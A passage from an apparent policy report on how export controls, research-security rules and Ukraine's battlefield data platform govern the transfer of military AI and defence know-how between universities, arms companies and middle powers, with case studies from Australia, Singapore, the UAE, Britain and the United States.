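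| 10C | An Australian abroad who helps a foreigner design, make, test or use military items | Part 1 only | The recipient is from the United States, Britain, Canada or New Zealand and gets the help in one of those countries |

There are other exceptions, but many do not cover the most sensitive items. Offenders face up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to A$825,000, or both. The government delayed criminal penalties for the new offences until 1 March 2025.

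Citizens of 31 approved countries, including Japan, India, South Korea and most of Europe, can usually see controlled technology in an Australian laboratory without a permit. Singapore, the UAE, Türkiye, Israel, Pakistan, Morocco and China were not on the list in December 2024. Among the main middle powers in this report, South Korea is therefore the only one besides Australia whose citizens usually have this access.

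### What the universities objected to and what they won

Australian universities depend on foreign researchers and feared that the bill would drive many of them away. *Key issues*, a chapter of an Australian parliamentary committee's report on the bill, sets out their objections. The former chief scientist Ian Chubb said the bill would reduce red tape for work with Britain and the United States but make it harder to work with long-standing partners elsewhere. The University of Melbourne pointed out that an Australian team could find it easier to work with a South Korean scientist living in America than with the same scientist living in Australia.

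Much of the dispute was about the definition of fundamental research, which the bill exempted. The draft definition covered only science and engineering. The Queensland University of Technology objected that linguists had contributed a good deal to large language models, but the exemption would not have protected their work. The university added that AI as such was not on the control list. A general method for recognising objects in images is therefore likely to be uncontrolled, but the information needed to build that method into a listed military sensor may be controlled.

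Universities also wanted Parliament to write the definition into the act, because a minister could otherwise change it partway through a multi-year research project. The defence department replied that it did not intend to stop foreign students or academics from working with Australian institutions. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the reforms, thought some academics wrongly believed the strictest rules would apply to them.

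The universities won most of what they asked for. Parliament put the exemption into the act, extended it to applied research and removed its restriction to science and engineering. It also required a review after three years and made it easier to add approved countries, according to Science Business' *Australia revises export law that could have hit global research collaboration* (2024). By August 2024 the government had added India and South Korea, which universities had named. Singapore, Indonesia and Malaysia, which the University of Sydney had also proposed, were still not on the list.

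The concession on existing research may have been smaller than it first appeared. Science Business reported that such work would stay under the old rules for a year. But the table of exceptions in Defence Export Controls' *Higher Education and Research Sector* (2024) applies this protection only to items and services supplied abroad. The universities were most worried about sharing technology with foreigners inside Australia, and for that the guide mentions only the six-month delay before penalties.

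The Group of Eight, which represents large research universities, welcomed the final act, but the Greens criticised it. Their senator David Shoebridge called it "an act of collective destruction" that would cut Australia off from most of the world's science. The exemption makes this very unlikely for work that universities publish. The Greens' worry is more reasonable for company-funded laboratories, where the exemption is easiest to lose.

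### A doctoral student in a company-funded laboratory

Suppose an arms company pays an Australian university to develop software that tells small drones from birds on a military radar. One of the doctoral students is from Singapore and has neither Australian residency nor a security clearance.

She begins by training a detector on public recordings, and the contract lets the team publish. Although the work has a practical aim, the exemption now covers applied as well as basic research. Her supervisor can discuss the results and share unfinished code with her without a permit, as long as the team intends to publish and nobody has restricted disclosure for security reasons.

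The company then sends the laboratory the design of its radar's signal processor. Like the American exemption, the Australian one does not cover a design that existed before the research began. If the design is on the control list, the supervisor needs a permit before giving the student access. Even sharing the password to a folder that contains the design counts as supplying it. The regulator requires a separate permit for each member of the team who receives the design.

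Next, the company asks for the right to approve papers before publication. The regulator gives a very similar example, in which a university laboratory develops a military radar with a defence contractor, and concludes that the work is not fundamental research. The student's own results may now also need a permit if they contain listed technology. Even a temporary ban on publishing removes the exemption until the ban ends.

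The answer changes with the people and the company:

- A South Korean student could see the radar design without an Australian permit, unless it was on the list of exclusions.
- A student from Singapore with permanent residence in Australia would count as an Australian person, so the offence would not apply.
- If the company was American and US arms rules covered the project, it would fail the Australian test for fundamental research. American rules on the student's nationality would apply as well.
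- The licence-free scheme would not help her, because she is not a citizen or permanent resident of any of the three AUKUS countries.

After her doctorate she goes home to Singapore. If her former supervisor flies there to help her test a military radar, he generally needs a permit under section 10C. The university needs a permit to email her the controlled design, and she needs one to pass it to a colleague in Singapore within a year. After a year she can pass it on without breaking Australian law.

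The rules would not touch the skills she had learned, which she could use for Singapore's armed forces the week she returned.

A company can avoid most of these problems by choosing its staff carefully. Lockheed's Australian laboratory employs only Australians with security clearances, while about 45 per cent of members at the institute it helped to found in Adelaide have non-Australian backgrounds. Many of these members may be citizens or permanent residents who would not need permits. Still, a company will find it simpler to share its more sensitive work in its own offices than on campus.

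### Thales's two laboratories in Singapore

The French company Thales has worked in Singapore both with a university and without one, which makes the country a useful comparison. CINTRA, its long-standing laboratory with CNRS and Nanyang Technological University, brings together French and Singaporean students and researchers on the university's campus. When Thales last renewed the agreement, it wanted results it could use in energy, sensors, acoustic and microwave devices, and circuits that work with light. Researchers used AI mainly to design new materials.

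Some of CINTRA's research could eventually improve radars, which use microwave components. Thales has not publicly linked any weapon to the laboratory, and materials research usually takes many years to reach a product. CINTRA has lasted because all three partners can benefit before that happens. Thales said the partnership helps it attract science graduates.

In 2025, Thales announced a counter-drone laboratory with the Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA), which develops and buys equipment for Singapore's armed forces. The laboratory had a much narrower task. A small drone reflects little radar energy, often about as much as a bird. A radar sensitive enough to detect every drone also picks up birds and other clutter, so operators waste time checking false alarms, but a less sensitive radar misses drones.

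Engineers from DSTA and Thales spent five months writing machine-learning software to reduce radar false alarms, and showed the prototype at a defence technology conference in Singapore. Thales said the results could "potentially" go into systems that the armed forces already use. Shephard's *DSTA collaborates with Leonardo, Thales and Safran for naval C-UAS* describes the radar work as part of an effort to protect ships from drones, which includes smart ammunition for the navy's 76mm guns. Better classification would help decide which objects those guns fired at, so the software is relevant to targeting, although Thales presents it as a way to help operators.

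### Was the university needed?

Singapore apparently did not need a university partner for the counter-drone software. The hard things to obtain were knowledge of the radar, examples of the drones and clutter it would see, and access to the people who operate it. Thales knew the radar, and DSTA brought a detailed knowledge of drones. A university would have had to get most of this from them and then keep some of it from its own students.

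The five months are a little misleading because Thales had supplied Singapore's armed forces for over 50 years and already had a radar centre there. A partnership without that history would have taken longer. It is also unfair to count CINTRA as slower, since it was doing different work.

The defence AI laboratory that the French and Singaporean governments set up at the National University of Singapore in 2023 is a closer comparison. The two governments were used to working together, having run more than 70 joint defence research projects since 1997, according to MINDEF's *Singapore and France Defence Ministries to Establish First Joint R&D Lab* (2023). Yet two years later they signed a letter of intent to involve military users and companies in developing the laboratory's software, according to MINDEF's *Defence Deliverables Signed During President Emmanuel Macron’s State Visit to Singapore*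 (2025). They also named autonomous systems and AI testing among its uses. The most likely reason is that researchers at a university and a national research agency could not make their work useful to soldiers without help from people who use and build military equipment; the counter-drone laboratory had both from the start.

DSTA has since made similar arrangements with other companies. In 2026 it expanded its work with the American company Shield AI on software that flies unmanned aircraft through missions. According to Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, DSTA's chief executive, Ng Chad-Son, wanted the agency to be able to develop and field such software independently, and said the work gave its engineers and aircrew hands-on experience. The same publication reported that the French AI company Mistral is also working with DSTA, on drone navigation and on AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks.

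Universities probably matter more at an earlier stage, when they train engineers. DSTA can work with companies as an equal only because it employs engineers who can follow and question what the companies do. Thales also needs university-trained engineers. In May 2025 it agreed with Singapore's Economic Development Board to open a branch of cortAIx, its AI unit, and planned to have several dozen AI specialists in Singapore within three years. Nobody has published where the engineers on the counter-drone project studied, so the universities' contribution to it cannot be measured.

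A government that already has an agency like DSTA can therefore get working military software sooner by inviting the company to work with it. A government without one may first need the university to train people who could staff such an agency.

### EDGE and Khalifa University

The UAE's plans are ambitious but mostly recent. In May 2026 Lockheed Martin and the Tawazun Council, the government body that develops the country's defence industry, agreed to set up a facility to design and assemble chiplets. Chiplets are small chips that engineers join in one package to do the work of a single large processor. The partners include Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi and EDGE, the state-owned arms group. They also plan a microelectronics research centre at the university, which would train Emiratis in chip design, according to Lockheed Martin (2026).

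The announcement is unusually explicit about the military purpose. HALCON, an EDGE company that makes guided weapons, plans to use the processors in its targeting and guidance systems to improve how they find and track targets. More computing power on board would let a weapon run a larger recognition model. KAIST, by contrast, played down how its object tracker might be used.

The centre, which is still at the announced stage, is to do research and train people, while HALCON installs the processors in weapons. The partners have not said whether HALCON will use anything the university produces. The agreement covers chip design and assembly but not manufacture, so the UAE would probably keep buying chips from abroad. Because the UAE is outside AUKUS, Lockheed would need American permission to share any controlled designs. The UAE could become able to adapt processors for its own weapons but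 still depend on American approval for the parts.

Lockheed has another link with Khalifa University. In 2014 it founded a Center for Innovation and Security Solutions in Abu Dhabi's Masdar City, whose subjects include AI, simulation, autonomous systems and data analysis, according to the company. The centre is operating, but Lockheed has published little about what it has built. Lockheed and the university have since announced plans to extend the centre to the university's main campus. It is unclear whether the chip centre will be part of the extension.

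Other foreign companies have ties to Khalifa University that have less to do with targeting. The French branch of the German sensor company HENSOLDT has a research agreement with the university on cryptography and the security of electronic systems.

Thales's planned AI unit in the UAE is barely documented. When Dassault Aviation (2025) announced a partnership with cortAIx, Thales's AI unit, that November, it quoted a Thales manager who said the unit would "soon" be in the Emirates. When cortAIx opened in Germany in January 2026, Thales listed five sites, in France, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Germany. There has been no public sign since then of an Emirati office, staff or university partner. Thales has made a firmer commitment to build a factory in the UAE for its Ground Master air surveillance radars, Zawya reported in 2025. That investment is part of the Tawazun Economic Program, the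 country's offset scheme.

EDGE can also get AI from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body that is not a university. The institute has turned some of its work into three start-ups. One of them, SIRBAI, makes software that coordinates large groups of autonomous machines, and another, TACTICAAI, combines data from many sources to advise commanders. They showed their products at an arms fair in Paris in June 2026, and the institute's *From Deep Science to Defence Deployment* (2026) describes them as supporting EDGE's defence business. The institute says that people will keep making the critical decisions. It names no armed force that uses the software, so these products are prototypes, though they are further along than anything from the planned centre at Khalifa University.

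## Chinese-funded centres and the tighter rules that followed, 2012 to 2026

While Australia was inviting Lockheed Martin and Saab onto its campuses, an Australian university and one of Britain's best-known universities were each working with a Chinese state arms group. These partnerships moved knowledge out of a middle power and into a great power's arms industry, the opposite direction from those in Islamabad and Rabat. Alarm over such centres shaped most of the research rules that Western governments have written since, so the rules target China and do much less about cases like a Turkish company teaching in Pakistan.

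### AVIC at Imperial College London

The Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC) builds China's fighters and military helicopters as well as civil aircraft. In 2012 it set up two research centres at Imperial College London, at an announced cost of £5 million. Smith reported in *Further developing Chinese aerospace industry partnership* that their stated aim was to help AVIC develop advanced commercial aircraft.

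The AVIC Centre for Structural Design and Manufacturing studied ways of shaping metal, including creep age forming, in which workers press an aluminium panel against a curved tool and heat it for hours. The heat hardens the alloy while the metal slowly deforms under the pressure, so the panel keeps much of the curve when it is released. Engineers have to predict how far the panel will spring back and make the tool more sharply curved to compensate. Imperial's researchers hoped to make large aircraft panels this way with cheap tools. Their colleagues at the AVIC Centre for Materials Characterisation and Modelling worked on strong aluminium and a durable transparent material.

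All of this was manufacturing know-how rather than AI. The Bucy report had recommended that the United States guard such know-how above all, and a process that shapes an airliner's wing panels can probably shape a bomber's too.

AVIC became one of Imperial's larger industrial sponsors. Imperial College London's *Funding received for formal research projects from "arms companies"*, which covers January 2017 to April 2025, lists £5–6 million for the manufacturing centre. Only two companies on the list spent more: Rolls-Royce, with £14–15 million, and AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, with £6–7 million. The Beijing Institute of Aeronautical Materials contributed another £4.5 million to the materials centre for work on batteries, jet engine components and impact-resistant aircraft windshields. Engines were the weakest part of China's stealth fighter, so the work on engine components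 may have interested its armed forces more than the work on wing panels did.

In September 2022 Imperial confirmed that it would close both centres. The decision came after the Export Control Joint Unit, the British government's licensing office, rejected two applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Imperial College London to close China-sponsored research centres* (2022). Alicia Kearns, who chaired a parliamentary committee on foreign affairs, later said that the manufacturing centre had closed because the unit refused it licences, not because the college "saw sense", according to the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Imperial told its critics that it regularly reviewed all its partnerships and that its research was open and routinely published.

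British export controls depend on where the recipient is. Imperial College London's *Do I need an export licence?* tells staff that the recipient's nationality does not matter, but that teaching an online class with one participant overseas can be an export if the subject is on a control list. A Chinese engineer at the London centre could therefore usually see the work without an export licence, although Britain vets many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects before granting a visa. Sending controlled results to AVIC in China did require a licence. Publishing the results would have removed this requirement, but a sponsor normally receives results, and much practical detail, before the paper comes out or without any paper.

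Neither Imperial nor the government seems to have published the two applications, so outsiders cannot tell which techniques worried the officials. The refusals came ten years after the centres opened, so they could stop new results from reaching AVIC but not the earlier ones. A later record, Imperial College London's *Funding from PRC*, dates the end of the materials centre to January 2024 but shows a payment of only £37.56, so the work had probably stopped well before then.

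The government's attitude had changed more than the research had. Chemistry World reported that Britain welcomed Chinese investment in its universities in 2012, but that in July 2022 the heads of the FBI and MI5 warned about Chinese economic espionage.

### CETC at the University of Technology Sydney

The China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) makes military electronics, including radar. It began working formally with the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) in 2015, and the two opened a joint centre in April 2017 (Bushell-Embling, *UTS co-founds Australia–China research centre*, 2017). CETC promised up to $20 million over five years, and both partners were to manage the centre (Electronics News, *Artificial Intelligence research venture between UTS and Chinese government*). The announced research subjects included AI, quantum computing, advanced materials and robots. It is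 unclear how much CETC eventually paid.

The partnership produced five projects. Three were on fast wireless links, one was on helping indoor robots work out where they were, and one was on analysing public security video to identify dangerous goods, terrorists and emergencies.

In May 2019 Human Rights Watch reported that police in Xinjiang, in western China, were using an app for mass surveillance, and named a CETC subsidiary as the supplier. UTS reviewed its partnership and concluded that the video project could not have contributed, because the police system was running before February 2018 and the project began that March (UTS (2019)). This argument holds for the system already in use but not for later versions. UTS also relied on CETC's assurance that it had not used the research in any products, while admitting that CETC's ownership and structure were opaque.

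The review recommended ending the video project because of worries about future use. It proposed finishing two of the wireless projects early because Australia's defence export regulator was taking so long to assess them. There is no public record of a refusal, but a long delay can have nearly the same effect on a fixed-term project, and it leaves no decision to appeal or examine. By October 2019 UTS had no plans for further work with CETC.

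The robot project was the one closest to military autonomy, but it received hardly any attention, and the university called it uncontroversial. In simultaneous localisation and mapping, a robot builds a map of an unfamiliar place while estimating its own position on that map. A drone can use this technique inside a building, or outdoors when an enemy jams satellite navigation. The centre's critics had good reason to focus on Xinjiang, where surveillance was already happening, but as a result nobody outside the university seems to have asked much about navigation.

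### AI projects that Britain stopped

The British case most relevant to AI was smaller than either AVIC centre. In 2019 the Jiangsu Automation Research Institute (JARI), a Chinese state body, agreed to pay Imperial's Data Science Institute £3 million over three years. The planned "Future Digital Ocean Innovation Centre" would work on ocean forecasting, a deep-learning framework for ocean data and machine learning for ports. JARI would also sponsor doctoral students.

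UK-China Transparency, a campaigning non-profit, obtained the emails behind the deal. Infosecurity Magazine's *China Attempted Covert Military Drone Tie-Up With UK University* reports that in one from 2018, written in Mandarin, JARI proposed military uses for the research, and that the group found no English translation of the proposal in the email chains Imperial released. The people who approved the contract may not have known about the proposal, but they could have found out what JARI does. Charles Parton, a China specialist, asked in RUSI's *Chinese firm sought to use UK university links to access AI* how hard it was to discover that JARI made weapons. Imperial ended the partnership in March 2021, after considering export law and consulting the government, and returned all the money. The case got no further than the announced stage, or perhaps a little way into staffing. It shows that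 a review early in a contract can prevent more than a refusal in its tenth year.

The University of Manchester ended a research project with CETC in February 2021, after a parliamentary committee accused the company of helping to persecute Uyghurs (Tidman, 2021, *University of Manchester ends research project with Chinese firm*). Export licensing had already limited the partnership. According to GoodElectronics, Manchester had finished one project, the government had rejected its licence application for a second, and the university withdrew a third application.

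In 2022 the business secretary used a different law, the National Security and Investment Act, to block a University of Manchester deal to license its SCAMP vision sensors to the Beijing Infinite Vision Technology Company. These chips process images on the sensor itself instead of sending every frame to a separate computer, which saves time and power on a small drone. The minister blocked the deal because the technology might help build defence capabilities, according to *University of Manchester's Chinese deal blocked as national security risk*. The act lets the government stop a foreign buyer from acquiring intellectual property whether or not the technology is on an export control list. It applies to buyers from any country, so ministers could also use it against a Turkish or Emirati company.

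Universities had few ways to catch such problems. John Heathershaw, a professor of international relations at Exeter, told the Foreign Affairs Committee that university ethics committees mostly check research on human subjects and do not ask who will use the results. Fiona Quimbre of the research institute RAND Europe had worked on a study based on interviews with more than 50 British academics. Most felt they had to manage on their own and wanted the government to name the Chinese bodies and the subjects to avoid. Such a list is easy to follow, which helps explain why the United States adopted one.

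### Conditions on American research money

American universities had similar ties. The US government responded mainly by attaching conditions to federal research money, and left the export regulations on university research largely unchanged.

| Measure | What it does | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential memorandum NSPM-33 (January 2021) | Tells agencies to collect more information on researchers' outside support and to require security programmes at large universities | Interference by any foreign government |
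| Section 1286 of the 2019 defence act, with later amendments | Makes the Pentagon list risky foreign institutions and recruitment programmes | Mostly China and Russia |
| Defence acts for 2025 and 2026 | Limit Pentagon money for fundamental research with listed institutions | Institutions on the Section 1286 list |
| Pentagon memo (January 2026) | Bars collaboration with, and equipment from, listed Chinese military companies | A separate list, under Section 1260H |

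President Trump issued NSPM-33 in the last week of his first term, and the Biden administration wrote the detailed guidance. A university that receives more than $50 million a year in federal research money must run a programme covering cybersecurity, foreign travel, insider threats and export control training. By February 2026 the main agencies were using common disclosure forms, but universities were still waiting for instructions on how to certify their programmes, according to the Association of American Universities' summary *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026).

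The Section 1286 list names universities, institutes and "talent programmes". Foreign governments use these programmes to recruit scientists who work abroad, sometimes while they keep their existing jobs. The Pentagon published such a list in 2023 and updated it in July 2026. According to Mayer Brown, the list now affects who can win grants, what researchers have to disclose and how other institutions regard them.

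The AAU describes the funding limit as a ban on Pentagon money for universities that do fundamental research with listed institutions, while AIP, the physics organisation, describes a provision that discourages such grants and lets the Pentagon waive the limit case by case. AIP's version is probably closer to how the limit works in practice, because waivers leave officials a choice. The 2026 act renewed the limit for only one year. According to Bill Sponsor, the Senate's bill for 2027 has sections that would extend it again and write the Pentagon's research security programme into law.

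Enforcement became tougher in 2026. In August the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to audit their partnerships, mostly with Chinese institutions, according to ABC News' *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions* (2026). In October it announced that all 30 had dealt with every tie to a listed body, through more than 80 "termination-related actions". Some of these were precautionary and involved unlisted partners, according to *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026).

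A House committee on competition with China described the same figure more simply than the Pentagon did, as more than 80 collaborations with "Chinese entities of concern". The precautionary terminations suggest that universities now avoid more than the law requires. This caution could eventually affect partners in middle powers, but the Pentagon has not published a breakdown of the terminations by country.

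### What Congress considered and what stayed the same

Several proposals in 2025 would have gone much further. The SAFE Research Act, which the House put into its version of the 2026 defence act, would have stopped all federal agencies from supporting researchers who had collaborated with "foreign adversaries" in the previous five years. Conferences and study abroad programmes counted as collaboration, according to the University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill is Released* (2025), so a scientist might have lost support over a conference that broke no rule at the time. Negotiators removed the act from the final law, along with a Senate proposal to bar any university with Pentagon research money from signing contracts with certain countries or listed bodies, and a House proposal to stop lead researchers on defence projects from working with listed bodies for three years.

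The Protecting American Research and Talent Act, a separate bill from September 2025, would deny federal money for fundamental research with any Chinese university that supports China's defence. In October 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, was still urging Congress to pass the SIRA Act, which would apply a similar standard across the whole government, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026). He had also asked the Pentagon to add more foreign institutions and recruitment programmes to its list.

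A rejected draft amendment addressed the know-how that people carry with them. It would have made universities track researchers who had worked on certain export-controlled subjects for the Pentagon, and report any who later worked for a foreign body of concern. This would have been intrusive and expensive, and it would have missed an engineer who left for a company in Türkiye or the UAE unless the government had put that company on a list.

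None of these measures changed the definition of fundamental research, which still follows the 1985 directive NSDD-189. An American professor can therefore still discuss such research with a scientist from a listed Chinese university without an export licence. But the professor's university may now lose Pentagon money as a result, a risk that applies mainly to work with China.

### Controls on AI models and chips

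American officials also tried to control AI models themselves. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The rule exempted models whose developers had published the weights.

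A threshold that high would not have covered target recognition. A good object detector needs around 10¹¹ calculations to process one image. Training takes about three times as many per image, and a developer might show the detector 35 million images, counting repeats. The total is about 10¹⁹ calculations, one ten-millionth of the threshold, so a joint centre could have trained thousands of such detectors without approaching it.

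The same rule limited exports of advanced chips, and this part would have affected middle powers. It put 18 close allies, including South Korea, Australia, Britain, France and Sweden, in a favoured group. Countries outside the group, including Israel, Türkiye, Singapore, the UAE, Pakistan and Morocco, would have faced limits on how much computing power they could import. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it and not enforce it.

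The newest control, in force since 19 November 2026, again targets China. It requires companies to have a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not import. Data centres in middle powers may lose some Chinese customers, but the rule does not limit what a Turkish or Israeli company can teach, and training a detector takes so little computing that most universities could do it on their own machines.

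### Which law applies when a Turkish or Israeli firm teaches abroad

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the closest thing to an international rule. Its 42 member states agree on lists of military and dual-use items to control, but it is not a treaty, and each government makes its own licensing decisions. Türkiye and South Korea are members. Israel, Pakistan, Morocco, Singapore and the UAE are outside it, though Israel follows the lists.

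The lists cover technology as well as goods, with exceptions for information already public and for "basic scientific research". Wassenaar defines this as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The American exemption is much broader because it also covers applied research. In 2023 the University of Sydney urged Australia to replace the Wassenaar wording in its controls with a definition closer to the American one, and the 2024 law largely did so.

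Research on recognising vehicles in fog has an obvious practical aim, so it does not count as basic research under the Wassenaar Arrangement. Unpublished work of this kind needs an export licence if it is on a control list, though general image detectors usually are not.

Israel's law is more explicit. The Defense Export Control Law of 2007 covers military know-how and services as well as equipment, and exporters generally need one licence to market them and another to supply them. An Israeli company would probably need permission before offering to teach a foreign university about guided weapons. The economy ministry separately licenses dual-use exports to civil users. The centre that Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) planned in Rabat was officially civil, so IAI might have needed a licence from that ministry, or none if the centre's subjects were not on a control list. No public record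 shows whether IAI applied.

A 2004 Turkish law requires the defence ministry's permission to export items on a military list, which includes related technology. Detailed drawings of the KAAN fighter would need this permission, so Turkish Aerospace presumably obtained it before its engineers in Islamabad used any. It is less clear how the law applies to an engineer who passes on the same knowledge in conversation.

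Each EU state licenses its own military exports, while a common EU regulation from 2021 covers dual-use items. Emailing listed technology from Paris to Rabat is an export. Teaching in person counts as technical assistance, which the regulation controls only if it may serve weapons of mass destruction, or military uses in a country under an arms embargo. The EU has no arms embargo on Pakistan or Morocco, though some member states have stricter rules of their own. In September 2021 the European Commission published guidance for universities on how to check their research, including a scale of technical maturity for judging whether a project is still basic research. The guidance is advisory and has no force outside the EU.

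### What the rules miss

Almost none of these controls would stop the Turkish Aerospace office at NUST. Pakistan's universities do not depend on Pentagon grants, so American funding conditions give them little reason to refuse a partner. The United States could block Türkiye's helicopter sale, but it could not block work on a scale model unless the model contained controlled American parts or technology. The remaining control is Türkiye's own licensing system, and Türkiye has a reason to approve the work because it wants Pakistan in the KAAN programme.

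This conflict of interest is probably the largest gap. The Turkish armed forces' foundation and the state procurement agency own most of Turkish Aerospace, and the Israeli state owns IAI. A government that licenses its own company's partnership can still have good reasons to refuse, such as keeping its best technology from a rival, but it has little reason to worry about how the partnership affects the recipient's neighbours. By contrast, the British office that refused Imperial's licences had no financial stake in AVIC.

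Another gap appears after the training. Pakistan's main law on sensitive exports, from 2004, covers nuclear and biological weapons and the means of delivering them, so a target detector could fall outside it. A Pakistani engineer could learn from a Turkish company and later teach people in a third country, perhaps without needing a Pakistani licence.

There is a reasonable case for leaving these gaps alone. China has the factories, test ranges and money to use what it learns, while most middle powers are short of at least one. Rules that cover everyone would also burden far more harmless research, and after the American audits universities already seem to be dropping partners that no rule forbids. Heathershaw argues that universities should be open about their agreements with authoritarian states everywhere, and he mentioned Gulf money alongside China. Publishing the agreements would be much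 less burdensome than licensing every partnership, and would work whichever country the money came from.

A rule that names countries also has a practical weakness, because sponsors can move. If British and American universities turn away AVIC and CETC, those companies can look for partners in Pakistan or the UAE, where British licences and Pentagon grants have little influence. There are no good figures on whether this is happening. A rule based on what the partners do would avoid the problem, but it would also cover Saab's engineers in Brazil and Thales's in Singapore, and the governments that compete for those sales have little reason to propose one.

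## Battlefield data and open AI models as other routes, 2022 to 2026

Joint centres have been slow to produce results. Turkish Aerospace flew its scale model more than five years after opening its Islamabad office, and Hanwha's 2018 centre at KAIST still has no well-documented prototype. Quicker ways to get recognition software have appeared since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine has labelled millions of battlefield images and lets some allies train models on them, and any engineer can download an open general-purpose model and adapt it. If these routes supply most of what a middle power wants, its universities' partnerships with foreign companies matter less than the earlier cases suggest.

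### What Ukraine has collected

Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, receives video from drones along the front. The state team that built it also runs Avengers AI Labs, a platform where companies train recognition models on 5 million labelled images. Most of the images come from Delta, and they show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models on the Avengers*.

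The 5 million frames are valuable for their labels and variety more than their number, which a camera filming at 30 frames a second would reach in about two days. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield* attributes the frames to tens of thousands of combat flights, an average of at most a few hundred per flight. A model trained on them has therefore probably been trained on images of the same type of tank in many kinds of weather and terrain.

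Ukraine already uses the data itself. Its detector searches more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, according to the ministry, finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. Models trained on the same data also steer drones. In one common use, an operator picks a target and the drone corrects its own course on the final approach. In another, the drone enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The ministry does not say whether a person has to approve the attack.

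A separate platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, started with ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets to help Ukrainian companies build drones that intercept other drones. It runs on software from the American company Palantir, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. More than 100 companies have used it, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

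### Who may train, and what leaves Ukraine

Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) reported in March that allies and foreign companies had been asking for Ukraine's battlefield data so they could train their models to recognise people and machines in battle. The Ukrainian cabinet set the terms of access that month in Resolution 310, which the law firm Asters summarises in *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* (2026). Ukrainian companies may apply and pay nothing. A foreign defence ministry can join under a treaty or an access agreement, unless its country is Russia, is under EU restrictions on arms transfers, has serious weaknesses in its money-laundering controls, or is on a Ukrainian list of offshore zones. Companies must have no Russian owners or managers and no businesses in Russia.

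The resolution forbids participants to copy or extract the images, so they bring their models to the platform and train and test them there. Livingstone reported that Ukraine also removes identifying details and delays the release of new frames to protect soldiers still at the front.

Partners cannot take the images home, but they can take home models trained on them. The resolution counts models among the project's military goods, which the defence ministry may export if Ukraine's export control service agrees. Denmark expects its own forces to use the models it develops with Ukraine, which would be impossible if the models had to stay on the platform.

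This matters when the enemy introduces a new vehicle or new camouflage. A partner could retrain its model on new images at home, but a model retrained only on new images tends to get worse at recognising the old ones. The usual remedy is to mix old and new images, and the old ones are in Ukraine. Partners will therefore probably have to keep returning there, much as buyers of Turkish drones depend on Turkish software updates.

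### Britain and Denmark

In Kyiv on 24 August 2026, President Zelenskyy and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed a declaration on military AI. The *Joint Declaration of Intent*, published by the UK government, creates no legal obligations. It divides the work between governments, companies and universities. The academic subjects it lists are autonomy, cyber security, synthetic data (artificially generated training examples) and AI assurance (gathering evidence that a system works as it should).

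Britain gained access to Avengers AI Labs and offered Ukraine the help of its universities, researchers and technology companies in return, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026). Universities therefore still have a role in this route, as part of what the richer country offers in exchange for the data.

The first pilot projects involved three small British companies, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral. One project turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that detect intruders, and Britain was about to try it at a defence site. It uses Ukrainian data, but probably not the Avengers frames, because those are images and the cables detect vibrations. The other project explores low-power chips for drones and robots. Neither project involves recognising targets, but a defence source said Britain was considering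 using the data for target recognition and decision support (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

By late September the British defence ministry was inviting up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, and particularly wanted technology that works without radio links or satellite navigation. The British companies will have to train their models inside Ukraine's protected system (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*). No British company has yet announced a model trained on the platform.

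Britain and Ukraine had already agreed in June 2025 to feed data from the front into British production lines, according to ASDNews' *Front Line Drone Technology to Fuel UK* (2025). The 2026 agreement added access to the training platform.

Denmark followed on 17 November, when its defence minister, Jeppe Bruus, signed a letter of intent with his Ukrainian counterpart, Yevhenii Khmara, and the Danish armed forces' AI centre obtained an agreement to use the platform, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua. A joint working group will coordinate the work, and defence companies from both countries are to take part, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026). The Danish announcement did not specify which military tasks the models would perform or when they would be ready (B.T.'s *Forsvaret skal træne kunstig intelligens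 på ukrainske krigsdata* (2026)). Bruus stressed testing, telling reporters that when Denmark develops its own drones, it will be able to test them in an environment based on battlefield data (B.T.'s *Danmark og Ukraine indgår AI-samarbejde om droner* (2026)).

Both countries' work on target recognition has only been announced, although the platform behind it is in daily military use. Joining also depends on whether Ukraine trusts the government, and none of the recipients in the university cases, such as Pakistan, Morocco or the UAE, seems to have announced access. The ban on companies with businesses in Russia might also exclude some Turkish and Emirati firms.

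### Airbus and the front line as a test range

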